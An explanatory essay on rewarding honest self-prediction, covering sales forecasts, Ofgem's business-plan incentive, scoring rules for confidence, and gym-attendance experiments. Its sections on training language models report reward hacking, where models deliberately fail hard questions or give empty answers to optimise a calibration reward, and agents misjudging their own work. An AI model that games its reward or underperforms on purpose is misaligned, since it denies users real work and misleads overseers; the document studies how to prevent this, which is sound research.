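Once the manager admits that a project is doubtful, the company will want to cancel it. It can avoid this temptation by leaving the decision to her. With a bonus of just over 25 for success and a token payment for cancelling, she will work hard and give up only the hopeless projects. If the company can't commit to this arrangement, it will cancel every project that it expects to lose money, and its profit in the example will fall from 66 to 58. In other cases, Levitt and Snyder find that the company does better not to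 ask for warnings at all.

They had no systematic data to test the model, so they offer examples. Outside auditors can report bad news freely because they aren't responsible for it. Some firms move a development team to a separate site with its own budget, which makes it harder for headquarters to interfere. A boss who is too busy to intervene may have the same effect. These examples fit the model, though firms may have other reasons for each.

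### Forecasts or menus for salespeople

A company that wants forecasts from its salespeople could use a menu of linear contracts or the scheme that Gonik introduced at IBM Brazil. Gonik's scheme pays a salesperson who reaches a given level of sales the most if they forecast that level. Fangruo Chen compares the two in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*. In his model, sales are the sum of the salesperson's effort, the state of the market and random noise. Only the salesperson knows whether the market is good or poor. The company has to decide how much to produce before it sees the sales, and loses money if it makes too much or too little.

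Chen worked out the most profitable version of each scheme in 81 cases, varying the market conditions, the noise, the salesperson's aversion to risk and the cost of production. On average:

- A single linear contract earned 3.97% less than Gonik's scheme.
- Gonik's scheme earned 4.27% less than a menu of two linear contracts.
- The menu earned 8.82% less than the company could have made if it had known the market and seen the effort.

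The company learns exactly which market it faces under both Gonik's scheme and the menu, so the menu's advantage doesn't come from better forecasts. Under Gonik's scheme, the salesperson works equally hard in either market. With the menu, the company can offer a high commission to salespeople who say the market is good and a lower one to those who say it is poor, which reduces the surplus it must leave to salespeople in good markets.

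In all 81 cases, the two markets differ by at least as much as the sales that an ideal level of effort would add. By Chen's formula, the best commission in a poor market is then zero. The salesperson there takes a flat salary and makes no effort, like the manager who takes contract A, and the salesperson in a good market keeps no surplus. The percentages might be quite different if the markets were more alike. Chen found that the menu's advantage grew as the difference between the markets increased. He also points out that Gonik's scheme is easier to extend to a new sales territory, because it needs only one more number, the quota, while a menu needs two more for each market condition possible there.

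The salesperson in this model knows the market without having to study it. Chen, Lai and Xiao (2016), in *Provision of Incentives for Information Acquisition*, assume instead that learning about the market takes effort. They compare a menu with a forecast-based contract, which pays a commission on sales and charges a penalty for any gap between sales and forecast. They find that the forecast-based contract can now be better.

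With a menu, market research is worthwhile to the salesperson only because it helps her choose between commission rates. To encourage more research, the company has to change those rates, but they also determine how hard she sells. The forecast-based contract can set the incentives for research and selling effort separately. If she works harder and raises her forecast to match, the gap between sales and forecast stays the same, so her selling effort depends on the commission and her research depends on the penalty. This works if effort raises sales without making them more or less predictable. The incentives can't be separated as cleanly for a yes-or-no event, because moving its probability p towards 0 or 1 always makes the event more predictable.

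The ranking can reverse again if the salesperson can leave or renegotiate after studying the market. The company must then offer terms that she would accept even in a poor market, and a forecast-based contract does little to prevent salespeople in good markets from profiting from those terms. Chen and colleagues find that the forecast-based contract still does better if producing too much or too little is very costly, and that the menu does better otherwise.

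### Ofgem's Information Quality Incentive

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, used a menu of this kind for the companies that run gas and electricity networks. These companies are monopolies, so Ofgem limits their revenue, and to set the limit it needs to know what they will have to spend. According to Utility Week, in the price controls it set in the 2010s, Ofgem approved the best business plans early and let those companies keep a larger share of any savings. The others had to resubmit their plans, and a scheme called the Information Quality Incentive (IQI) compared their forecasts with Ofgem's own estimates.

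Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), prepared for a workshop with the companies, includes the payment matrix for transmission networks ("totex" is total expenditure). The table shows part of the matrix for a company that Ofgem thinks should spend £100m. Forecasts, spending and rewards are in millions of pounds.

| Actual spending | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 | Forecast 140 |
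|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 | 0.50 |
| 110 | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 | −2.88 | −3.50 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 | −7.13 | −7.50 |
| 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | −11.38 | −11.50 |
| 140 | −17.50 | −16.63 | −16.00 | −15.63 | −15.50 |
| Share of savings kept | 50% | 48% | 45% | 43% | 40% |

The best entry in each row is where the forecast equals the actual spending. Within each column, the entries change linearly with actual spending, and together the columns form a rule of Savage's type. A company that forecasts low costs keeps a larger share of its savings, as the low-cost firm did under the fixed price. Whatever its forecast, it gains at least 40p from each pound it saves, so it never has a reason to waste money.

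However, the companies' forecasts were systematically too high. More than halfway through the price controls for three of the four sectors, Ofgem found that companies had asked for more than they now expected to spend. Some of the difference may have been savings the companies hadn't foreseen, but Ofgem suspected that some companies had padded their forecasts.

The matrix gave companies little reason not to overstate their costs, because a company that overstates them by £10m loses only about £0.125m. In Ofgem's example from the gas distribution matrix, a company that spends £85m receives £12.4m if it forecast correctly and £12.1m if it forecast £105m.

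The scheme is also proper only if the forecast can't influence Ofgem's own estimate. Under the transmission matrix, a £1m increase in that estimate is worth about £0.5m to the company. If padding a forecast by £10m led Ofgem to raise its estimate by even £0.25m, the company would recover what the padding cost it.

Another rule probably obscured the incentive. Ofgem set each company's allowance at 75% of Ofgem's own estimate plus 25% of the company's forecast, so a higher forecast seemed to bring in more money, but the matrix offset this by reducing the upfront payment. In 2018 Ofgem showed that it could produce the same rewards with less confusion without the 75/25 rule.

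Ofgem also changed the scheme after companies had submitted their forecasts. The competition authority's determination in *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015) describes the resulting dispute over electricity distribution. Ofgem had lowered its cost estimates late in the process, and under the original terms none of the five remaining company groups would have earned an upfront reward. It therefore moved the break-even point from 100% of its estimate to 102.9%, which cost consumers about £290m. Three groups then received rewards, although all five had forecast costs 4% to 13% above Ofgem's estimate.

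British Gas, which pays to use the networks, appealed, arguing that the change couldn't improve forecasts companies had already made and would teach them to expect lenient treatment next time. Ofgem replied that companies would stop trying to submit good forecasts if it could wipe out their rewards by changing its estimates afterwards. Both arguments depend on what companies expect in later rounds, which the matrix leaves out. The competition authority partly upheld the appeal and cut the companies' revenue by about £105m, according to *Electricity distribution*, a commentary by the economics consultancy Oxera.

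At the 2018 workshop, Ofgem considered three replacements. One was a stronger version of the IQI, in which overstating costs by £20m would lose a company £2m instead of £0.3m. But small differences from Ofgem's estimate could bring severe penalties. Another was a matrix from Ofwat, the water regulator. Under this matrix, a lower forecast never reduces a company's reward, whatever the company later spends, and usually increases it. This encourages ambitious forecasts rather than honest ones, though companies might still forecast high if they feared that a low figure would reduce their allowance.

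The third proposal dropped the company's forecast from the calculation. The share of savings a company kept would depend on how much of its spending Ofgem could estimate for itself. If Ofgem could estimate £600m of the spending in a £1,000m plan, and let the company keep half of the savings on that part and none on the rest, the company would keep 30% of savings overall.

Oxera (2020) reports that Ofgem moved in this direction for the next round of electricity distribution controls. The regulator proposed to set each company's share according to its own confidence in the cost estimates, and to add a Business Plan Incentive for ambitious, high-quality plans. Ofgem kept the incentive for the transmission and gas distribution controls that took effect in April 2026. According to Oxera (2025), the results ranged from a penalty of 0.118 percentage points on the return on equity to a reward of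 the same size, and six of the eight companies earned rewards.

Ofgem decides these rewards when it assesses the plans, so they don't depend on whether a company later spends what it forecast. Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending that companies requested. It may have been right to refuse the rest, but a company that expects a cut of this size has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

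## How should confidence in one's own answer be rewarded?

A student who answers a question and then states how sure she is that her answer is right has made a self-prediction. Her knowledge limits how far she can raise the chance of being right, but she can always make sure she is wrong by writing an answer she knows is false.

Suppose a student's best guess has a 0.4 chance of being right, and her tutor marks only her confidence, using the Brier score. The score is −(r − y)², where r is the confidence she reports and y is 1 if her answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a perfect forecast scores 0. If she gives her best guess and reports 0.4, her expected score is −0.24. If she writes nonsense and reports 0, she scores 0. Nonsense therefore scores better than any answer she isn't certain of, since even an answer with a 0.99 chance of being right has an expected score slightly below 0.

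The success bonus described earlier fixes this problem. With 1 extra mark for a right answer, nonsense still scores 0, but the honest guess now has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16. In general, an honest answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p².

The problem arises only because she rates an answer she supplied herself. If the tutor prints four options and asks for the probability that each is correct, she can't affect which one is correct, so the plain Brier score is safe.

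### The random-threshold method

Experimenters can also pay for confidence using a method that already includes the bonus. The subject can win a fixed prize, say $8. She states a probability r that her answer is right, and the experimenter draws a number t uniformly at random from 0 to 1.

- If t is at most r, she wins the prize if her answer is right.
- If t is above r, she enters a lottery that gives her the prize with probability t.

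The first case happens with probability r, and she then wins with probability p. The second case adds the sum of all the lottery chances between r and 1, which is (1 − r²)/2. Her overall chance of the prize is therefore

rp + (1 − r²)/2.

A slightly higher r changes this by p − r per unit, so she should raise her report until r = p. If she overstates her confidence, she sometimes bets on her answer when the lottery would have been better. If she understates it, she sometimes gets a lottery worse than her own answer. With an honest report, her chance of the prize is

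p² + (1 − p²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2.

This never falls as p rises, so she has no reason to fail on purpose. The table compares it with the two ways of marking the student.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Brier score plus a bonus of 1 | Chance of the prize under the random threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

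Each value in the last column is half the value to its left, plus 0.5, so the two methods rank all actions in the same order. But if effort reduces the agent's payoff, the prize must be worth twice as much as a mark to give the same incentive to work.

Healy presents the method as a list of 100 choices. In each row, the subject chooses between being paid if the event happens and a lottery for the prize, with a chance of winning that rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The experimenter picks one row at random and pays the subject what she chose there. She only has to choose the option she prefers in each row, whereas a scoring rule that pays in chances of a prize also requires her to combine her own uncertainty with the lottery's odds as the theory says she should. No row pays her more for a wrong answer, so she can see without calculating that failing on purpose gains her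 nothing.

The experimenter can also make some rows more likely to be picked than others. A right answer then raises the agent's chance of the prize by exactly the probability that t is at most r, which can't be negative. Healy shows that an expected-score curve can be turned into such a list only if it starts flat at p = 0 and reaches a height and a slope of 1 at p = 1. A convex curve that starts flat never falls, so no list of this kind rewards deliberate failure. The plain Brier curve slopes downwards at first, so no list can reproduce it.

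The method has some effect on how hard people try. Being right adds r, the subject's report, to her chance of winning, so someone who reports 0.9 has a good reason to check her work, and someone who reports 0.05 has almost none. The experimenter also has to keep t secret until the task is over. A subject who learns early that t is above her report will get the lottery whatever she answers, so she has no reason to keep working.

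### Do people try to game the payment?

Experimenters usually can't tell whether a subject has misreported, because they don't know what she believes. Healy and Kagel therefore put people in teams of two who had to agree on a report, and read their chat for signs of manipulation. They assigned 122 subjects to the list, 122 to a Brier score paid in chances of winning a prize, and 63 to a version that gave no details of the payment. Everyone received $12 and could win another $8.

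Few teams tried to manipulate anything. Under the list, one team experimented with the payoff calculator and another reported something other than its stated belief. Under the Brier score, ten teams experimented with the calculator, one misreported its belief, and one did both. On an easy question, the probability of drawing a red marble when 12 of 20 are red, between 92% and 97% of individuals answered correctly under all three versions. In preliminary tests of a scoring rule that rewards exaggeration, only one of more than 30 subjects mentioned that reward in the chat, and their partner dismissed the idea.

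Healy notes that a 2022 study by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found much more misreporting under the Brier score, and he isn't sure why the results differ. Among other differences, participants in the 2022 study entered a number with a slider instead of typing it in a box.

The questions Healy shows are about marbles, coins and what other students know, so these subjects couldn't change the outcome. When subjects can change it, two methods that pay the same on average can create opposite incentives. Healy and Kagel made the Brier score pay the same on average as the list by adding a fixed amount based on their best guess of the subject's belief. Suppose they had used the same adjustment for a subject who thought her own answer had a 0.4 chance of being right. If she was honest, she would have a 0.58 chance of the prize under either method. Failing on purpose would lower that chance to 0.5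 under the list but raise it to 0.7 under the adjusted Brier score.

### Training a language model to state its confidence

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model produces many answers to each question, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more common. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This doesn't reward the model for distinguishing a guess from a solid answer, and models trained this way tend to be overconfident.

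Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after each answer, and added the Brier score to the usual reward:

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the student's mark with a bonus of 1. A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one −q².

Their theorem has two parts. For any given answer, honest confidence earns the most, and among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. More generally, if a right answer earns λ and the model loses a penalty S(q, y) for its confidence, where S is a proper scoring rule turned into a loss, the second part holds exactly when

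S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

This is the same alignment condition as for product launches, so a bonus of 1 is just enough for the Brier penalty, and no finite bonus is enough for the logarithmic score. The theorem describes which outputs earn the most, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on two sets of questions. One was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The other set contained 15,000 maths problems. They then tested each model on similar questions and on several datasets from other fields.

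To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average is the calibration error, and 0 is perfect.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy in other fields | Calibration error in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
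| HotpotQA: usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: usual reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths: with the Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The model stays almost as accurate as under the usual reward, and its confidence becomes far more reliable. In unfamiliar fields, though, its confidence is still off by more than 20 percentage points on average.

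A model could get a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy every time, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. A second measure detects this by comparing right and wrong answers and counting how often the right one gets the higher confidence, which would be 0.5 by chance. The model trained with the Brier score reached 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.67 on maths, while the one trained with the usual reward reached 0.50 and 0.47. On maths, a separate model trained only to judge the answers scored higher, at 0.78, but it has to be trained and run alongside the first.

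Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the instructions, which also required the new model to write an analysis of its doubts before stating a number. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to the model trained with the usual reward, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

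### Models that fail on purpose

Damani and colleagues also tried the Brier score without the bonus. They started with a model that the usual reward had already made accurate, and its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated. The model need not have planned this, because training reinforced the outputs that scored best.

If the bonus is too small, a model earns more reward by deliberately failing, but only on hard questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They tested it by doubling the Brier penalty while keeping the bonus at 1. The expected reward for an honest answer is then p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. A model that maximised its reward would answer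 the questions it was more likely than not to get right and deliberately fail the rest.

They trained several small models. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter one, Qwen2.5-3B, on some of the question sets.

| Questions | Usual reward | Brier score alone | Double penalty, bonus of 1 | Damani's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA with paragraphs removed: easy | 62.7% | 0% | 53.0% | 63.2% |
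| The same: medium | 42.5% | 0% | 23.2% | 41.8% |
| The same: hard | 21.0% | 0% | 9.6% | 20.3% |
| Big-Math: hard | 32.3% | 0% | 31.9% | 31.2% |
| DeepMath: easy | 53.1% | 0% | 0% | 51.1% |

On the modified HotpotQA, the double penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. But on Big-Math the model kept trying the hard problems, and on DeepMath it gave up on everything, including problems it could have solved about half the time. Tan and colleagues leave the explanation for these differences to future work.

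Results with the logarithmic score were also mixed. In a guessing game that Damani and colleagues designed to be very uncertain, a model trained with the logarithmic score and a bonus learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time. On HotpotQA, the same reward did not cause this problem, and accuracy was 59.5%. A bad rule may therefore appear safe in one trial and fail in the next, which is a good reason to choose a rule that passes the test in theory.

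The new experiments also test Damani's rule. In the table, accuracy under the rule is within about two points of accuracy under the usual reward. Damani and colleagues got similar results with two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-8B's calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.23, down from 0.36.

### The same rule from a random threshold

A user may want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is at least t, and to decline otherwise. If the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, it does best to answer exactly when its chance of being right is above t. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried training a model this way, telling it a different random t each time. But the model declined about as often whatever t was, and declined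 too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers aren't penalized.

They then had the model state a confidence instead, and averaged the reward over all possible thresholds. For this they used a rescaled reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining. If the model answers whenever its confidence q is at least t, and all thresholds are equally likely, the average reward is

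2qy − q²,

which is Damani's rule. It is also the random-threshold method from the laboratory, with 1 for winning the prize and −1 for missing it. Declining takes the place of the lottery, since a lottery with a chance t of winning is worth 2t − 1 on average.

Tan and colleagues prove that every smooth reward that encourages both honest confidence and best effort takes this form. It is an average over thresholds, which may be weighted unequally, plus a fixed amount for a right answer and an equal or smaller amount for a wrong one. A developer can therefore choose the weights without giving the agent a reason to fail deliberately.

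The choice of rule still affects the errors that remain after training. When Tan and colleagues used rules that penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence, the models generally ended up more overconfident, even though reporting confidence honestly earned the highest reward under every rule.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) returns to the approach that failed for Wu and colleagues. It trains a model to answer or decline at whatever confidence target the user states, with no separate step for turning a confidence into a decision. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward and adds the model's confidence in its reasoning to its confidence in the answer.

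### Separating the answer from the forecast

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together lowers accuracy. With Qwen3-8B on five maths benchmarks, their method matched the accuracy of the usual reward and beat Damani's rule by 4.3%. It also cut the calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

They attribute the loss to a conflict between the two goals. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so training that makes right answers more common also raises the model's average confidence. This works against calibration if the model is already overconfident. The short version of their proof includes the rise in confidence but omits the rise in accuracy, which would narrow the gap between the two. Such a conflict is compatible with Damani's theorem, because two goals can conflict during training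 and still have the same best final answer.

The shape of the reward may also contribute. Under Damani's rule, an answer given with confidence q earns 2q more if it is right than if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.05 the difference is only 0.1, compared with 1 under the usual reward. Unless the training algorithm rescales the rewards, the model learns less from its rare successes on hard problems.

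Ma and colleagues' method applies the reward for correctness only to the words of the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration only to the stated confidence. The calibration reward depends on both whether the answer was right and how many of the model's other attempts at the same question were right. This reward can no longer change the answer, just as rewarding a weather forecaster for accuracy doesn't change the weather, so a bonus is no longer needed to keep the answer honest.

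Damani and colleagues had tested a simpler version of this separation. They took a model already trained for accuracy and applied the Brier score only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% on HotpotQA instead of collapsing, but the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 when they trained both together. The two groups disagree about which approach works better, but neither result settles the question, because they used different tasks and Damani and colleagues trained the two parts one after the other, while Ma and colleagues trained them side by side.

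### Coding agents that predict their own running time

Rewards can only draw out what a forecaster knows or can learn. A 2026 experiment tested how well coding agents predict their own behavior when they aren't rewarded for accuracy. The researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to estimate how many minutes they would need to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, and then to rebuild them.

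| Agent | Average estimate | Average running time | Estimates within a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 99 minutes | 85 minutes | 64% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 72 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 1% |

Claude Code and Codex both tended to guess about an hour and a half, whatever the task. Claude Code's estimates look much better mostly because its runs happened to take about that long. On its shorter runs, it overestimated as badly as Codex did.

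Asking for an estimate just before the work could change how long the agent works, so in later experiments with newer models, the researchers took the estimates in separate sessions. On a broader set of 235 tasks, counting only successful runs, Claude Code with Fable 5 overestimated its time by a factor of 3.1 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 9.9. In the program-rebuilding tasks, letting the agents read the documentation or explore the program first didn't make their estimates more accurate.

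The agents were much more accurate at estimating how long they had worked after they had finished. With the full session record, which contains many timestamps, they were off by only a few percent. Without the timestamps, their errors grew considerably.

They were less reliable at judging the quality of their work. Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for a run that scored below 50, while Opus 5 usually marked itself more than 10% too low. On one program that both agents rebuilt badly, each guessed a score of about 70, but the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

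Since the agents gained nothing by misreporting, these errors mainly reflect how little they could predict about themselves. The experiment didn't vary the reward, so it can't show how much rewards would help. Damani's results suggest that training on a suitable reward can improve a model's knowledge of its own accuracy. Such training may also improve its knowledge of its own running time.

If the reward depended only on accuracy, Codex could keep predicting 72 minutes, finish in 17.5, and then wait until 72 minutes had passed. As with Bacon and colleagues' software workers, the reward would also have to decrease as Codex used more time.

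## Can people who expect to break their resolutions be paid to predict themselves?

A proper scoring rule keeps a person's self-prediction honest as long as she wants the same thing when she predicts as when she acts. But people often make plans that they don't want to carry out when the time comes. Someone who knows this about herself may use a paid forecast to push herself to follow through, and the forecast is then no longer honest.

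### Present bias

Suppose a gym visit has a value of −6 on the day, because of the effort, and 10 later, because of better health. A present-biased person counts whatever happens today in full and multiplies everything in the future by a factor β below 1, here 0.5. When she thinks about going tomorrow, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the visit is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 and she plans to go. When tomorrow comes, the effort counts in full, so the visit is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 and she stays home.

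Economists call her sophisticated if she expects this and naive if she doesn't. A naive person believes her later self will have a β of 1, and so expects to go. Most models also allow for people who know they have a problem but underestimate it, and so expect a β̂ between the true β and 1.

Paying people to predict their gym visits affects both their forecasts and their visits. Acland and Levy, two economists who ran a gym attendance experiment, wrote that this problem had "no accepted solution". A sophisticated person, meaning one who expects to break her resolutions, may also want the payment to change her behavior. She then has a commitment motive to name a high figure, so that the reward will make her later self try to reach it.

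### Why the report exceeds the conduct

The following derivation applies the earlier formulas to an agent with two selves. The self who acts would choose probability p₀ without payment. The self who reports wants her to choose a higher probability, p₁. Each loses k/2 times the squared distance between the actual probability and the one she prefers. The principal pays the Brier score multiplied by e.

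After a report of r, the actor earns e(2r − 1) more if the event happens than if it doesn't. She raises the probability until this equals her marginal cost, k(p − p₀), so she chooses

f(r) = p₀ + e(2r − 1)/k.

Now let the reporter consider a slightly higher report. This has two effects on her payoff, per unit of r:

- If conduct stayed the same, her expected score would change by 2e(f − r).
- The higher report also raises the probability by 2e/k. To the reporter, each unit of probability is worth e(2r − 1) − k(f − p₁). Because the actor has set e(2r − 1) equal to k(f − p₀), this simplifies to k(p₁ − p₀). The effect through conduct is therefore 2e(p₁ − p₀).

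For a consistent agent, p₁ equals p₀ and the second effect vanishes, which is why she is honest. Here the two effects add up to

2e[(f − r) + (p₁ − p₀)],

which is zero when

r − f = p₁ − p₀.

So the report exceeds the conduct by the amount by which the two selves disagree. Substituting for f gives a report of (kp₁ − e)/(k − 2e), which is the best report as long as k is greater than 2e and the probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

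With p₀ = 0.3, p₁ = 0.6 and k = 2, the results are as follows.

| Scale of the score, e | Report | Conduct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.611 | 0.311 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At e = 0.1, the only report that would turn out to be accurate is 0.278. Reporting 0.611 instead lowers her expected score by about 0.010, but it also makes her more likely to go, which is worth about 0.020 to her.

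Smaller stakes don't help, because they reduce both what she loses by reporting falsely and how much the false report moves her later self, each in proportion to e. Large stakes eventually close the gap, but only by forcing her to go every time. The principal can't fix the problem with another smooth, strictly proper rule either, because the rule's curvature multiplies both effects and so cancels out, just as e does.

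### The same report from someone who doesn't know

A naive person expects her later self to prefer p₁. She reports the probability p at which e(2p − 1) = k(p − p₁) and expects to act on it. Solving for p gives the same formula, (kp₁ − e)/(k − 2e), so at e = 0.1 she also reports 0.611, but she then goes with probability 0.311.

Her belief about her later self doesn't affect her report. If she thinks that self will prefer some probability q, she expects to act with probability q + e(2r − 1)/k. Her report is higher than this by p₁ − q, so q cancels. The principal learns roughly what she would like to do, but can't tell from the score whether she is mistaken about herself or trying to push herself.

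The match is exact because both selves have equally steep cost curves. A standard model of present bias gives only a close match. Suppose the effort of going to the gym varies from day to day, with all levels in some range equally likely, and the score is paid later. A sophisticated person's report then exceeds her actual attendance by a fraction 1 − β of that attendance. With small stakes, a naive person's report exceeds hers by a fraction 1/β − 1. If β is 0.8, the sophisticated person's report is 20% too high and the naive person's is 25% too high. A principal who didn't already know β could not use this difference to tell the two people apart.

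### What is a dollar per visit worth?

Another approach is to ask how much a person would pay to receive a higher reward for each visit. Suppose she expects to go 8 times next month, and someone offers to raise her reward by 10 cents a visit. If she is consistent, the increase is worth 80 cents to her. It may lead her to go a little more often, but by the envelope theorem those extra visits add almost nothing to its value, because she was nearly indifferent about them. Dividing the 80 cents she would pay by the 10-cent increase gives the number of visits she expects.

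Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, work out what changes under present bias. Let b be the later benefit of a visit and p the reward per visit. A person who expects a later β̂ thinks that her later self will skip any visit that costs more than β̂(b + p). From today's point of view, a visit at that margin still yields a gain of (1 − β̂)(b + p), so she will pay something for the additional visits. For a rise of Δ in the reward, its value per dollar is approximately

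average forecast + (1 − β̂)(b + p + Δ/2) × (increase in forecast)/Δ,

where the average is taken over her forecasts before and after the rise. Carrera and colleagues call the second term the behaviour change premium.

For example, suppose a reward of $1 per visit, up from nothing, would raise her forecast from 8 to 8.5 visits. A consistent person with these forecasts would value the reward at $8.25. With β̂ at 0.84 and b at $9.66, the averages Carrera and colleagues estimate, the premium adds 0.16 × 10.16 × 0.5, or about $0.81, so she values the reward at $9.06. A researcher who took that price as her forecast would overestimate it by about 0.8 visits.

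Reducing the rise doesn't remove the premium per dollar. In the two-selves example, the reporter values a small bonus at f + (p₁ − p₀) for each unit paid, so she makes the same error as under the scoring rule. The price becomes useful when the researcher also has an unpaid forecast. The table shows what different people would do when the stakes are close to zero, assuming they answer unpaid questions honestly.

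| Person | Unpaid forecast | Report under a small Brier score | Value of a small bonus, per unit | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, wants 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wants 0.6, foresees 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Wants 0.6, expects 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The person knows she has a problem if the price exceeds her unpaid forecast, and she underestimates the problem if that forecast exceeds what she actually does.

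### Gym visits

Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, recruited 120 students and staff at Berkeley who said they did not regularly go to a gym. They offered half $100 for going eight times in a month. Before and after that month, everyone valued coupons that paid $1, $2, $3, $5 or $7 for each day they went to the gym in a given later week. They did this by choosing between a coupon and various fixed sums. The coupon and the sums were all payable at the end of that week, so impatience for money could not affect the choice.

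Acland and Levy also asked people, without paying for accuracy, how often they would go if they held the coupon. To make the choices real while handing out few coupons, they carried out one randomly chosen decision by one randomly chosen person. After the last round of questions, they surprised each participant with one of the coupons. This let them compare forecasts with attendance under the same reward, so the coupon's effect on attendance did not distort the comparison.

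People expected to go far more often than they did. Forecasts made before the month were 2.5 to 5.5 times actual attendance, and those made after it were 2 to 4 times. The estimates imply that before the month, people expected about 3.3 visits in a week with a $1 coupon and 5.3 in a week with a $7 coupon. The $1 coupon raised attendance by about 0.6 visits and the $7 coupon by about 2.4, from a base of well under one visit a week.

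The prices that people put on the coupons implied slightly fewer visits than their unpaid forecasts did. Acland and Levy took this as a sign that people did not value being pushed to go, which fits naivety. This is weak evidence, because a consistent person would also value a $7 coupon at less than $7 for each visit she forecasts, since she would make some of those visits only for the money. She should price the coupon as if she would go about 4.1 times, which is her average forecast as the reward rises from $0 to $7, on Acland and Levy's figures. People priced it as if they would go 4.7 times. That suggests some demand for a push, though the price list moved in steps of one visit, which is almost too coarse to detect a difference of this size.

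Acland and Levy also reported that the paid month left people with a gym habit they had failed to predict. *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* traces this result to misreported estimates. The corrected figures don't confirm that a habit formed, so people were right not to predict one. This objection applies only to the habit, not to the much larger gap between forecasts and attendance.

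Carrera and colleagues ran a bigger experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants forecast their attendance over the next four weeks at rewards from $0 to $12 per visit. They also stated what each reward was worth to them, under a procedure that made an honest valuation their best choice. The researchers then randomly assigned rewards to some participants and counted visits.

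On average, participants overestimated their attendance but paid more for the rewards than a consistent person would. The premium implied they valued an additional visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00, so they were partly aware that they would go less often than they wanted. Carrera and colleagues estimate an average β of 0.55, a β̂ of 0.84 and a later benefit of $9.66 per visit. A person with these values wants to go whenever the effort costs her less than $9.66, expects to go when it costs less than $8.11, and goes when it costs less than $5.31.

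Some participants also received information about their past attendance and a warning that members tended to overestimate their visits. This lowered β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78, so people can learn about their own bias, but these participants still greatly underestimated theirs.

### Choosing a penalty is a poor forecast

Many earlier studies treated demand for commitment as evidence that people foresee their own weakness. Carrera and colleagues tested this by offering a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only for going to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. The conditional payment can never pay more, so a person should choose it only if she wants the incentive to go. Of the participants, 64% chose it at 8 visits, 49% at 12 and 32% at 16.

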